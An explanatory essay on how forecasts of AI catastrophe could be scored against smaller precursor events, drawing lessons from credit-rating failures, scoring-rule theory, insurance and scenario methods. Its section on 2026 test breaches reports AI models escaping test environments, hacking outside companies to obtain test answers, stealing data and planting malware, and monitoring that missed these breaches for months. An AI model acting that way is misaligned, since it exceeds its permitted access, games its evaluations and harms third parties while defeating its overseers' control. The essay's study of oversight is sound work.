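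Private ratings might allow a better test. A researcher with access to them could take similar borrowers that one agency rated in the same year, some privately and some publicly, and track defaults in both groups for several years. If the private group defaulted more often at each grade, that would suggest that public scrutiny keeps ratings stricter. The comparison would have to account for the fact that borrowers may choose private ratings because they have something to hide.

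## Proposals to score AI risk forecasts on precursor events, 2025–2026

No major AI developer appears to have published a numerical probability of catastrophe as its official forecast. California and the European Union now expect developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, but developers still mostly state the results in words, which nobody can score.

### What developers have to report

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California Legislature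 analysis and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* set out the main reporting duties.

| What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | The public |
| A transparency report before it releases a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | The public |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
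| Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Under California's *SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services will receive both risk assessments and incident reports, which are roughly what a scorer would need. The bill exempts both from the state's public records law, so outsiders will not see them.

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code requires signatories to model how serious harm could occur and to estimate the risk. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define these, and experts disagree on what they are.

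Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. No developer gave probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios or stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not set a maximum acceptable probability for it.

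Anthropic published its first Risk Report under a new policy in February 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The next one came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). However, the report gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers.

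In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the reasoning in Anthropic's August report in detail. Part of that report concerns misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that a well-informed person would consider unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides this risk into several types and each type into three factors: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying numbers for the three factors would give an expected harm, but Anthropic instead uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and concludes that the risk is low. Mowshowitz accepts that the breakdown is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

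Anthropic has already changed these ratings in response to smaller events. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because recent security incidents made the company less certain. It also corrected a rating in its February report from very low to low after discovering a gap in its filters against biological misuse, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes.

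The corrections are to Anthropic's credit, but terms like "low" are like credit ratings published without default statistics. "Low" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so readers can't tell how far the estimate moved or compare it with another developer's. Quartz reported that Anthropic's proposals for federal law would require developers to publish summaries of their safety tests and have at least one independent evaluator review the findings, but these requirements would not obviously make the terms more precise.

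### Abaluck's AI forecasters

Economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026) proposes a system that would produce probabilities and act on them. Abaluck argues that many current policies wait for a model to demonstrate a dangerous capability, by which time a dangerous change may already have happened.

1. A government agency or outside body builds several AI forecasters, called evaluators, from different frontier models.
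2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. They run in secure environments and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.
3. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carries on as planned.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the estimates into a headline figure, for example by taking the highest of the various risks.
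5. If the figure crosses a threshold, the developer pauses frontier development and human auditors investigate. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Abaluck leaves the threshold for later analysis, beyond arguing that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action.

Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, the evaluators suppose that OpenAI gives the public access to a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced protection against biological misuse. They estimate the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause.

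Since nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe many times, Abaluck would test the evaluators on events that happen more often. Some of these, such as the release dates of new models, their benchmark scores and changes in company valuations, test general forecasting skill and the value of inside information. Others are more closely connected to catastrophe, such as security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself without help, and success at persuading people to take costly actions. The evaluators would also have to beat prediction markets and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) on the same questions.

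In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best AI models forecast about as well as the median forecaster from the general public, but still worse than superforecasters. Superforecasters' predictions would therefore supplement the evaluators' at first. The models were improving quickly, so general forecasting skill is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

A more lasting difficulty is that the trigger prevents some forecasts from being tested. Suppose the evaluators put the risk from releasing GPT-7 without the extra safeguards at 5%, and the regulator blocks the release. The forecast's condition is never met, so nobody learns whether 5% was reasonable. Only forecasts low enough to allow a release could be compared with outcomes. Rating agencies have less of this problem because a company with a poor rating usually continues to operate and either defaults or doesn't.

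### From security incidents to a million deaths

Abaluck says evaluators must pass the tests on frequent events before anyone relies on them for catastrophes. That is a sensible minimum, but the tests would not check evaluators' estimates of how often a smaller event turns into a disaster, which are crucial to forecasting catastrophes.

Suppose two forecasters both expect 20 serious security incidents next year. One thinks 1 in 10,000 such incidents would grow into a disaster, and the other thinks 1 in 200 would. They therefore put the chance of a disaster that year at 0.2% and about 10%, yet they get identical scores for predicting incidents. If 20 incidents occur and none becomes a disaster, the result favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

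The ratings record gives reason to doubt that accuracy on precursor events would carry over to catastrophes. S&P had a good record of rating companies, but the default rates it assumed for mortgage securities proved far too low. Those ratings also depended on the chance of many defaults happening together, which its record on single defaults could not test.

An evaluator that moves from security incidents to a million deaths makes both jumps at once. A biological disaster is a different kind of event from a break-in to a computer system, and it also requires several things to go wrong together: someone has to want to cause it, get real help from the model, succeed in the physical world and avoid being stopped. A good forecasting record on security incidents mostly concerns whether a model's safeguards hold.

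The evaluators would, however, have more information than the agencies' CDO groups, which worked only from letter grades. The evaluators could read a developer's code and research notes, and might notice that two safeguards depend on the same piece of software. They would also forecast the disaster directly instead of deriving the forecast from a formula. These are reasons to expect better forecasts of disaster, but the scores on smaller events would still not show whether those forecasts were better.

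### Risk models that assume independence

The alternative to a direct forecast is a risk model, which divides a catastrophe into steps, estimates each one and combines the results. For an AI-assisted cyberattack, the inputs might be the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed such models in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and call this assumption "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They did not count how many models make this assumption, but their criticism carries some weight because several of them helped build the two modelling approaches that the paper compares.

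Assuming that the stages are independent can change the estimate a hundredfold. Suppose an attack has three stages and a new AI model has a 10% chance of being able to complete each one. If the three abilities are independent, the chance that it can complete the whole attack is 1 in 1,000. If a model that can complete one stage can always complete the others, the chance is 1 in 10. Forecasts of the individual stages would score the same in both cases.

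Accounting for the dependence between inputs takes a lot of work, since a model with five inputs has ten pairs to consider and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra estimates may be too uncertain to be worth including. S&P had the same difficulty estimating the correlation between mortgage securities.

No one can check the finished model against results either. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Such trials could improve the estimate for one step, but to learn how the steps depend on each other, researchers would have to follow the same people and the same AI system through every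 step.

The models also cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so workshop participants thought that many current methods may give a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator cannot use a lower bound to establish that the risk is below some limit. Jackson and colleagues argue that, for many decisions, agreement between models on which precautions work best may matter more than agreement on the expected damage. This resembles the rating agencies' defence of rank-ordering and has the same limits. A ranking can help a developer choose between two precautions, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether the better one is enough. Jackson and colleagues accept that setting thresholds may require more cautious estimates.

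### The breaches during tests in 2026

Several developers disclosed serious near misses in the summer of 2026. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes the main ones. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. In response, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

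Freedman and Hadfield campaign for independent verification of AI developers and use the incidents to argue for it. But Anthropic's own account supports their point that developers can overlook such events. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In August, it found another set of transcripts, from tests with internet access, that the scan had missed. These included a fourth breach, from January 2026.

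According to Freedman and Hadfield, the first three breaches that Anthropic found happened after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, so they clearly had a common cause. Three breaches in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, but that is the rate once a test has been connected to the internet by mistake. The chance of such a mistake has to be estimated from very few examples, however many tests each one exposed, so the large number of transcripts does not make the overall estimate precise. Company defaults present the same problem, because a single recession can cause many of them.

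It is less clear whether breaches at different developers share causes. The immediate causes differed, because OpenAI's models had to break out of their environment while Anthropic's already had an outside connection. But both companies relied on a closed environment to contain a model under test, and in both cases the model entered other people's systems while pursuing its task. Developers also use broadly similar training methods, so the same tendency could appear in several companies' models around the same time. The disclosures came close together partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for breaches, and the ones it found had happened months earlier, so the timing is little evidence either way.

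The delay would also have made early scores wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% chance that an Anthropic model would break into an outside system during a test in the first half of 2026. No such breach was public at the end of June, so the forecast would have earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Once Anthropic found the January breach, the correct score would have been 0.9025, which is very poor.

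Outsiders still lack the counts that scoring would need. In August, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. Casar (2026) complained in September that the company's reply did not address the question. A developer may also publish its own assessment before it has reviewed all the evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that when Anthropic published its August Risk Report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a further incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute.

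### Ratings and AI forecasts compared

| | Company ratings | Forecasts of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | A few agencies with decades of results | Mostly developers assessing themselves |
| Events | 3,556 defaults in S&P's study of 1981–2024 | A handful of public breaches and no catastrophe |
| Clarity of outcomes | Creditors notice a missed payment, though definitions of default vary | Developers may not notice a breach for months |
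| Shared causes | Mainly recessions and interest rates | Possibly common training methods, testing mistakes and safeguards |
| Changing technology | Usually slow | New models within months |
| Who pays | Usually the borrower | Usually the developer |

Precursor scoring could reduce the shortage of events to score, since evaluators might make hundreds of forecasts a year about benchmarks and release dates. However, the most frequent events tend to have the least to do with catastrophe. Release dates, for example, reveal almost nothing about biological risk, and the serious biosecurity failures that would reveal a good deal should be rare.

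More forecasters would not necessarily provide more independent opinions. S&P and Fitch gave the same rating to 81% of the structured securities they both rated, but their agreement did not make those ratings right. AI evaluators built from a few frontier models could likewise share blind spots. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the risks of similar AI systems. Abaluck proposes using models from different sources and hiding their identities from developers. These measures are mainly meant to prevent collusion and would do less to prevent unintentional errors that all the models share.

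The definition of default can change an agency's results considerably, but whether a company missed a payment is seldom in doubt. Scoring an AI forecast may require judging whether a model was a "substantial contributing factor" in a disaster. Jackson and colleagues say it is already hard to separate the contributions of AI and people in ordinary cyberattacks, and that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's role. Abaluck's contracts would settle the wording in advance, but someone would still have to establish the facts.

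The biggest difference from credit ratings may be how quickly AI changes. The default record for companies is useful partly because a B-rated manufacturer in 2020 had much in common with one in 1990. Mortgage securities are a closer precedent, since S&P's correlation assumption went from fairly harmless to dangerous in about three years as the contents of CDOs changed. AI developers replace their models more often than that, and they also revise their standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in less than five months, and the previous one had revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Even after years of scoring, forecasts from different periods could be barely comparable.

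### Weil's case for insurance

Under most current proposals for outside checks, the developer would choose and pay the checker. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil (2026) objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this arrangement recreates the conflict of interest at the credit rating agencies. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor.

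Supporters of the licensing model reply that the government could revoke the licence of any auditor that is too lenient. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, answers that the government would then need enough expertise to second-guess the auditors' technical judgements, and that its lack of such expertise was the main reason for using private auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support independent audits but share some of the concern about leniency. They want standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

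The comparison with rating agencies is fair on incentives, but the agencies' failure in 2007–2009 also came from untested estimates of default rates and correlations. An auditor with no conflict of interest could make the same kind of mistake about AI.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, while insurers would judge how safe each developer was and set its premium accordingly. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underestimated the risk and lose customers if they overestimated it. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires.

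Having to pay for mistakes gives an insurer a reason to be accurate, but it does not supply the missing evidence about rare events. In the mortgage crisis, the insurer AIG and several banks had their own money at stake in CDOs and still lost heavily. Weil accepts that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

Weil also concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital could lose at most that much, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost to society would rise by $9 billion a year but the insurer's expected loss would rise by only $90 million, so the insurer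 would have little reason to find out which figure was right.

For these risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. Weil might also make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. Weil also favours punitive damages after near misses, set high enough that the developer pays for the disaster it nearly caused. To set these damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the near miss was to become a catastrophe, and scoring forecasts on precursor events does not test such estimates.

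Abaluck's proposal deals with the conflict of interest more directly than auditing or insurance, because a public agency or its contractor would run the evaluators. Developers would still supply the information and would have an interest in hiding anything that might trigger a pause. Abaluck recommends auditing the data and imposing heavy penalties, including criminal ones, for concealment, but concedes that nobody can entirely prevent AI models from hiding code from the evaluators.

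### The case for scoring precursors anyway

Precursor scores are more useful for identifying bad forecasters than for confirming good ones. Suppose a developer forecasts a 1% chance each month that a model will break out of a test environment, and it happens in four months out of twelve. If the forecast were right and the months were independent, the chance of at least four such months would be about 1 in 200,000. Even after allowing for a shared cause, it would be hard to keep trusting that developer's forecasts of rarer events that depend on the same safeguards. Early missed payments could have shown in the same way that the agencies' mortgage ratings were unreliable.

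Smaller events can also disprove an assumption behind a forecast of catastrophe. As Mowshowitz describes it, part of Anthropic's case for a low risk was that its monitoring would detect models behaving very badly. Anthropic had not noticed that about 141,000 test runs may have had internet access, or that some of them had led to real break-ins, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This shows that one reason for expecting a low probability of catastrophe was weaker than it seemed, though it does not tell us what the probability is. Anthropic was right to become less confident. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where near misses are often early signs of a failure that later does great harm.

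Developers that work to improve their scores on small incidents could also make a catastrophe less likely, even if nobody could say by how much. Weil argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses are largely the same ones that reduce the risk of disaster, such as better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI systems. The breach at Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and Weil expects the worst scenarios to involve the same failures.

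This argument is persuasive for accidents during testing and for stolen models. It is weaker where a precaution removes only the separate causes of small failures, as spreading mortgages across the country did. An AI developer could similarly fix every faulty test environment and have far fewer breaches, while its models remained just as likely to break into other people's systems if they found a way out.

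## What could be reported beside a precursor score

A precursor score measures how well someone forecast smaller events one at a time, which can leave out a lot of risk. As an invented example, suppose five AI developers each have a 5% chance of a serious security incident in any quarter. If the incidents are independent, three or more developers will have one in the same quarter about 0.12% of the time, or about once in 216 years.

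Now suppose the developers share some software. In 4% of quarters, a flaw in it raises each developer's chance of an incident to 80%, and in all other quarters the chance is 1.875%. Each developer's overall chance is still 5% (0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 1.875%), but three or more now have incidents together in about 3.8% of quarters, or about once every six or seven years.

| Developers with an incident in a quarter | Independent | Shared flaw |
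|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 87.3% |
| One | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| Two | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Three or more | 0.12% | 3.8% |

As with the senior tranche, forecasts of 5% for every developer would earn the same expected score whether incidents are independent or there is a shared flaw. Waiting for a cluster of three or more incidents is also slow. The chance of five years without one is about 98% if incidents are independent and about 46% if there is a shared flaw, so five such years favour independence by a factor of only about 2.

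### Scoring the joint forecast

A regulator could ask forecasters for a whole column of the table instead of five separate figures. The joint logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so comparing two forecasters requires only the ratio of their probabilities. If a cluster occurred, that ratio would favour the shared-flaw forecast over the independent one by a factor of 33.

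The score is much less useful until a cluster happens. Eighteen quarters without incidents and two with one incident each would favour the shared-flaw forecast by a factor of only 1.5. The same twenty quarters would favour a third forecast, which gives every developer a 1.875% chance and leaves out the flaw, over the correct one by a factor of 2.2.

A simpler check compares how often clusters happen with how often the forecaster expected them. *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies* (2026) applies it to occasions when two cryptocurrencies both lose more than their forecast limits. In the AI example, the chance of seeing any cluster in eleven years is 5% if incidents are independent and 82% with the shared flaw. The check would therefore usually distinguish the two cases, but AI developers would have replaced their models many times during those eleven years.

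The logarithmic score also needs an explicit probability for whatever happens, which forecasters who work from simulations often cannot supply. Two alternatives need only simulated outcomes. The first is the energy score:

Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and the double bars denote distance. In the example, the distance between two outcomes is the square root of the number of developers for which they differ. A forecast scores well if its draws are close to the actual outcome without being needlessly spread out.

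The energy score is strictly proper, so the true joint forecast has the best expected score. In a single quarter, though, a worse forecast can score better. Lower scores are better, and if all five developers have incidents, the forecaster who assumed independence scores 1.96 while the one who allowed for the flaw scores 2.00. The correct forecast therefore scores slightly worse in the quarter that matters most, and its advantage on average comes from the quiet quarters.

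The variogram score looks at the difference between each pair of results:

Variogram score = Σ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over all pairs, and p is a positive number that the scorer chooses. In the example, the difference is 1 if exactly one of two developers has an incident and 0 otherwise. The chance of a difference of 1 is 9.5% if incidents are independent and 4.8% with the shared flaw, so the score can distinguish the two forecasts. However, if all five developers have incidents, the differences are all 0, and every forecast gets the same score as it would in a quarter with no incidents.

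Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested how often scores for multivariate forecasts detect a bad forecast. They used 30 observations and set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time. When the forecast's correlations were wrong, the energy score detected the error 11–27% of the time on average, depending on the type of error, and the variogram score 11–32%. A score applied to one variable at a time detected it 8–9% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. To match the logarithmic score at detecting missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of observations.

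The results were better in a test based on solar power, where both scores always caught a forecast that ignored correlations completely. How well the scores detect errors therefore depends on the data and the size of the error. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) recommend using several scores, each aimed at a feature people can interpret. They also show that a proper score remains proper when applied to a summary of the outcome. A regulator could therefore report a Brier score for the forecast probability that three or more developers will have incidents, alongside a score for the whole table.

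Scorers can also check whether a score depends on how a forecast links events to one another. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) shuffles simulated weather forecasts to break the links between locations and measures how much the score changes. If shuffling incidents between simulated quarters hardly changed a developer's score, a good score would be little evidence that the developer had forecast clusters of incidents well.

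### What Brehmer and Strokorb proved

Some scores give extra weight to extreme outcomes. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022), for example, describes versions of the energy and variogram scores that do this for severe weather. But *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that under any proper scoring rule, weighted or not, a forecast can be badly wrong about the extreme tail of a distribution and still have almost the best possible expected score.

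An invented example shows why. Suppose 1 in a million security incidents causes more than $1 billion of damage. A rival forecast blends 99.9% of the true distribution with 0.1% of another in which 10% of incidents cause that much damage. The blended probability is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. But the rival's expected logarithmic score is worse by at most −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 per incident. After 1,000 incidents, the typical evidence against it would be a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.7.

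The proof extends this to every proper score. Shrinking the second distribution's share of the blend can make the expected penalty arbitrarily small. But if that distribution has a heavier tail, it still determines how the blend behaves at sufficiently extreme values, however small its share. The result covers the worst possible loss, how quickly larger losses become rarer, and a standard measure of how readily two quantities reach extremes together.

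The theorem implies that a nearly perfect score does not prove that a forecast's tail is nearly right, though scoring may still expose some wrong tail forecasts. Forecasts of fixed events can be scored even when the events are rare. Given enough observations, a Brier score can test the forecast chance that damage exceeds $1 billion, or that three of five developers have incidents in one quarter. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that very high quantiles, such as the loss exceeded once in 1,000 incidents, are easier to score than the properties in their theorem.

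### A ladder of severities

Developers could also forecast a series of increasingly severe events. This works well for asteroids, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how frequency falls with size and extend the pattern to impacts nobody has observed. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

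For AI, a ladder would make some disagreements about disasters testable much sooner. The two forecasters both expect 20 serious incidents a year, but one thinks 1 in 10,000 would grow into a disaster and the other thinks 1 in 200 would. Suppose each spreads that chance evenly over four steps.

| Expected number per year | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 20 |
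| Damage above $1 million | 2 | 5.3 |
| Damage above $30 million | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Damage above $1 billion | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Disasters | 0.002 | 0.1 |

After five years, the first forecaster would expect 10 incidents to have caused more than $1 million of damage and the second would expect about 27, which is a large enough difference to test.

The ladder is weakest at the top, where few incidents are available to test it. Another forecaster could agree with the first about everything up to $30 million but believe that half of the incidents above that level become disasters. This again gives 0.1 disasters a year, and only one incident every five years would test that belief. A ladder also assumes that the same process produces small and large events. That is reasonable for asteroids, but a ladder built from US mortgage losses before 2007 would have been falsely reassuring.

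### Publishing assumptions and shared components

A forecaster can state the assumptions behind a joint forecast long before anyone can test them. In the example, the most important assumption is how often the shared flaw appears. The table below varies that frequency while keeping each developer's overall chance of an incident at 5%.

| Share of quarters with the flaw | Chance of three or more incidents in a quarter |
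|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 5.7% |

When there is an appreciable chance of a flaw, the joint risk is almost equal to that chance. This table would show readers which figure to question, even if they didn't believe any particular row. US rating agencies now publish a form with each rating that serves a similar purpose.

Developers could also report results under a stated stress scenario, such as a flaw that gives each of them an 80% chance of an incident. The chance of a cluster would then be 94%. A stress result shows how bad things would be if the scenario happened, but not how likely the scenario is. It also covers only causes that somebody has thought of, and it helps only where analysts apply it. S&P, for example, did not apply its depression test to mortgage CDOs.

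A more direct way to find shared causes is to list what the developers have in common, such as cloud providers, testing contractors and security software. Suppose three of the five use the same contractor, and each quarter there is a 1% chance that it makes a mistake that causes an incident at all three. The chance of a cluster is then at least 1%, more than eight times the figure for independent incidents. An auditor could find these overlaps in contracts and system records before any incident occurs.

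An inventory of the components and suppliers that developers share is probably the most useful addition to a precursor score, because it could reveal a dangerous dependence in advance. The rating agencies looked for such overlaps in CDOs built from corporate CDOs. But an inventory can include only components that someone can name. If similar training methods gave several developers' models the same dangerous tendency, the inventory would not show it. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal their suppliers, so the auditor might have to publish only the overlaps.

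### Keeping the tail estimate separate

A developer could publish its estimate of the chance of catastrophe on a separate line and say plainly that nobody has scored it. An invented report might look like this after five years in which two of the five developers each had one incident.

| Figure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of single incidents | Brier score of 0.02 | 100 outcomes |
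| Chance of a cluster in a quarter | 3.8% | Assumes a flaw in 4% of quarters; no cluster yet |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 0.2%, plausibly 0.02–2% | Judgement; unscored |

The layout makes clear that the good score in the first row does not show whether the 0.2% estimate is right. Some readers would still misunderstand, just as people treated letter grades as measures of absolute risk despite the rating agencies' disclaimers. A separate line would help most if regulators also stopped developers from citing their precursor scores as evidence for their catastrophe estimates.

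Scoring becomes harder still if a forecast leads to action, as it would under Abaluck's proposal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing, which reduces cases and so makes the forecast wrong. One partial remedy is to forecast outcomes separately with and without the action.

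Ordinary proper scores can reward dishonesty when forecasts influence decisions. An evaluator could report, whatever it believes, a 50% risk if training continues and almost none if it pauses. If the regulator then orders a pause and no catastrophe follows, the evaluator earns an excellent score for the second forecast, and nobody can check the first because training did not continue. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores cannot solve this problem in general, but they find solutions for restricted cases, such as when the forecaster's reward also depends on how well the decision turns out.

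### Whether tail estimates should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would not base any policy on the last row of such a report. They argue that a forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has neither of the first two, so forecasters have only judgement to rely on, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

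They think a good record on other questions would not settle the matter, because it hardly reflects errors about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

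Those numbers are large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered identical questions under the same assumptions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts for either score. That falls to about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A well-designed test could therefore detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. But if the forecaster's lowest probability were 1 in a million, the test would need around ten million forecasts of even rarer events, and more if the events shared a cause. So the objection is too strong for moderately rare events but sound for the rarest ones.

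Narayanan and Kapoor worry mostly about overestimates, which they think are common among people drawn to the subject. Forecasters can also underestimate risk, as S&P did in its mortgage ratings, and a developer assessing its own product also has an incentive to do so.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators often act on risks that nobody can measure precisely, including climate change and pandemics. He recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Applying this rule still requires some judgement of probability, because somebody has to decide which risks are too small to count. Tokson also suggests estimating the probability of each step towards extinction from historical parallels and multiplying the results. This works only if each probability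 assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Otherwise, the calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent.

Decisions about safeguards imply an estimate of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and its only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A regulator who refuses to discuss probabilities still has to either require the safeguard, which makes sense if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000, or reject it, which makes sense if the chance is below that.

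Publishing the break-even figure would be more honest than publishing a precise estimate, because officials would only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't help officials decide on a costly safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

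### Scenario writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more disciplined way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. The proposal is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers are asked to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected. For AI, the process would run in rounds.

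1. An agency's writers produce a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any real events.
4. The agency combines these figures into an overall estimate and publishes it with the story.
5. The writers start on a new story.

The overall estimate is the sum of each story's probability times its loss. A story with a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and losses of $20 billion would add $40 million a year. Because the underwriters don't write the stories, they can be sceptical and give even a frightening one a very low probability. A detailed story also shows where someone could have intervened, which is useful even if the probability is wrong.

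The terrorism programme is a weaker precedent for estimating probabilities because it does not ask insurers how likely the attack is. It mainly asks how much they would lose if the attack happened, which they can work out from their policies and the map. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on the estimates without a real catastrophe. The underwriters would also have none of their own money at stake, unlike the insurers in Weil's proposal.

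In their mathematical model, analysts who skip this exercise underestimate the risk. This result follows largely from the assumptions that such analysts notice only some of the imagined catastrophes and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters were too optimistic, as the rating agencies were about housing, more stories would not correct the total.

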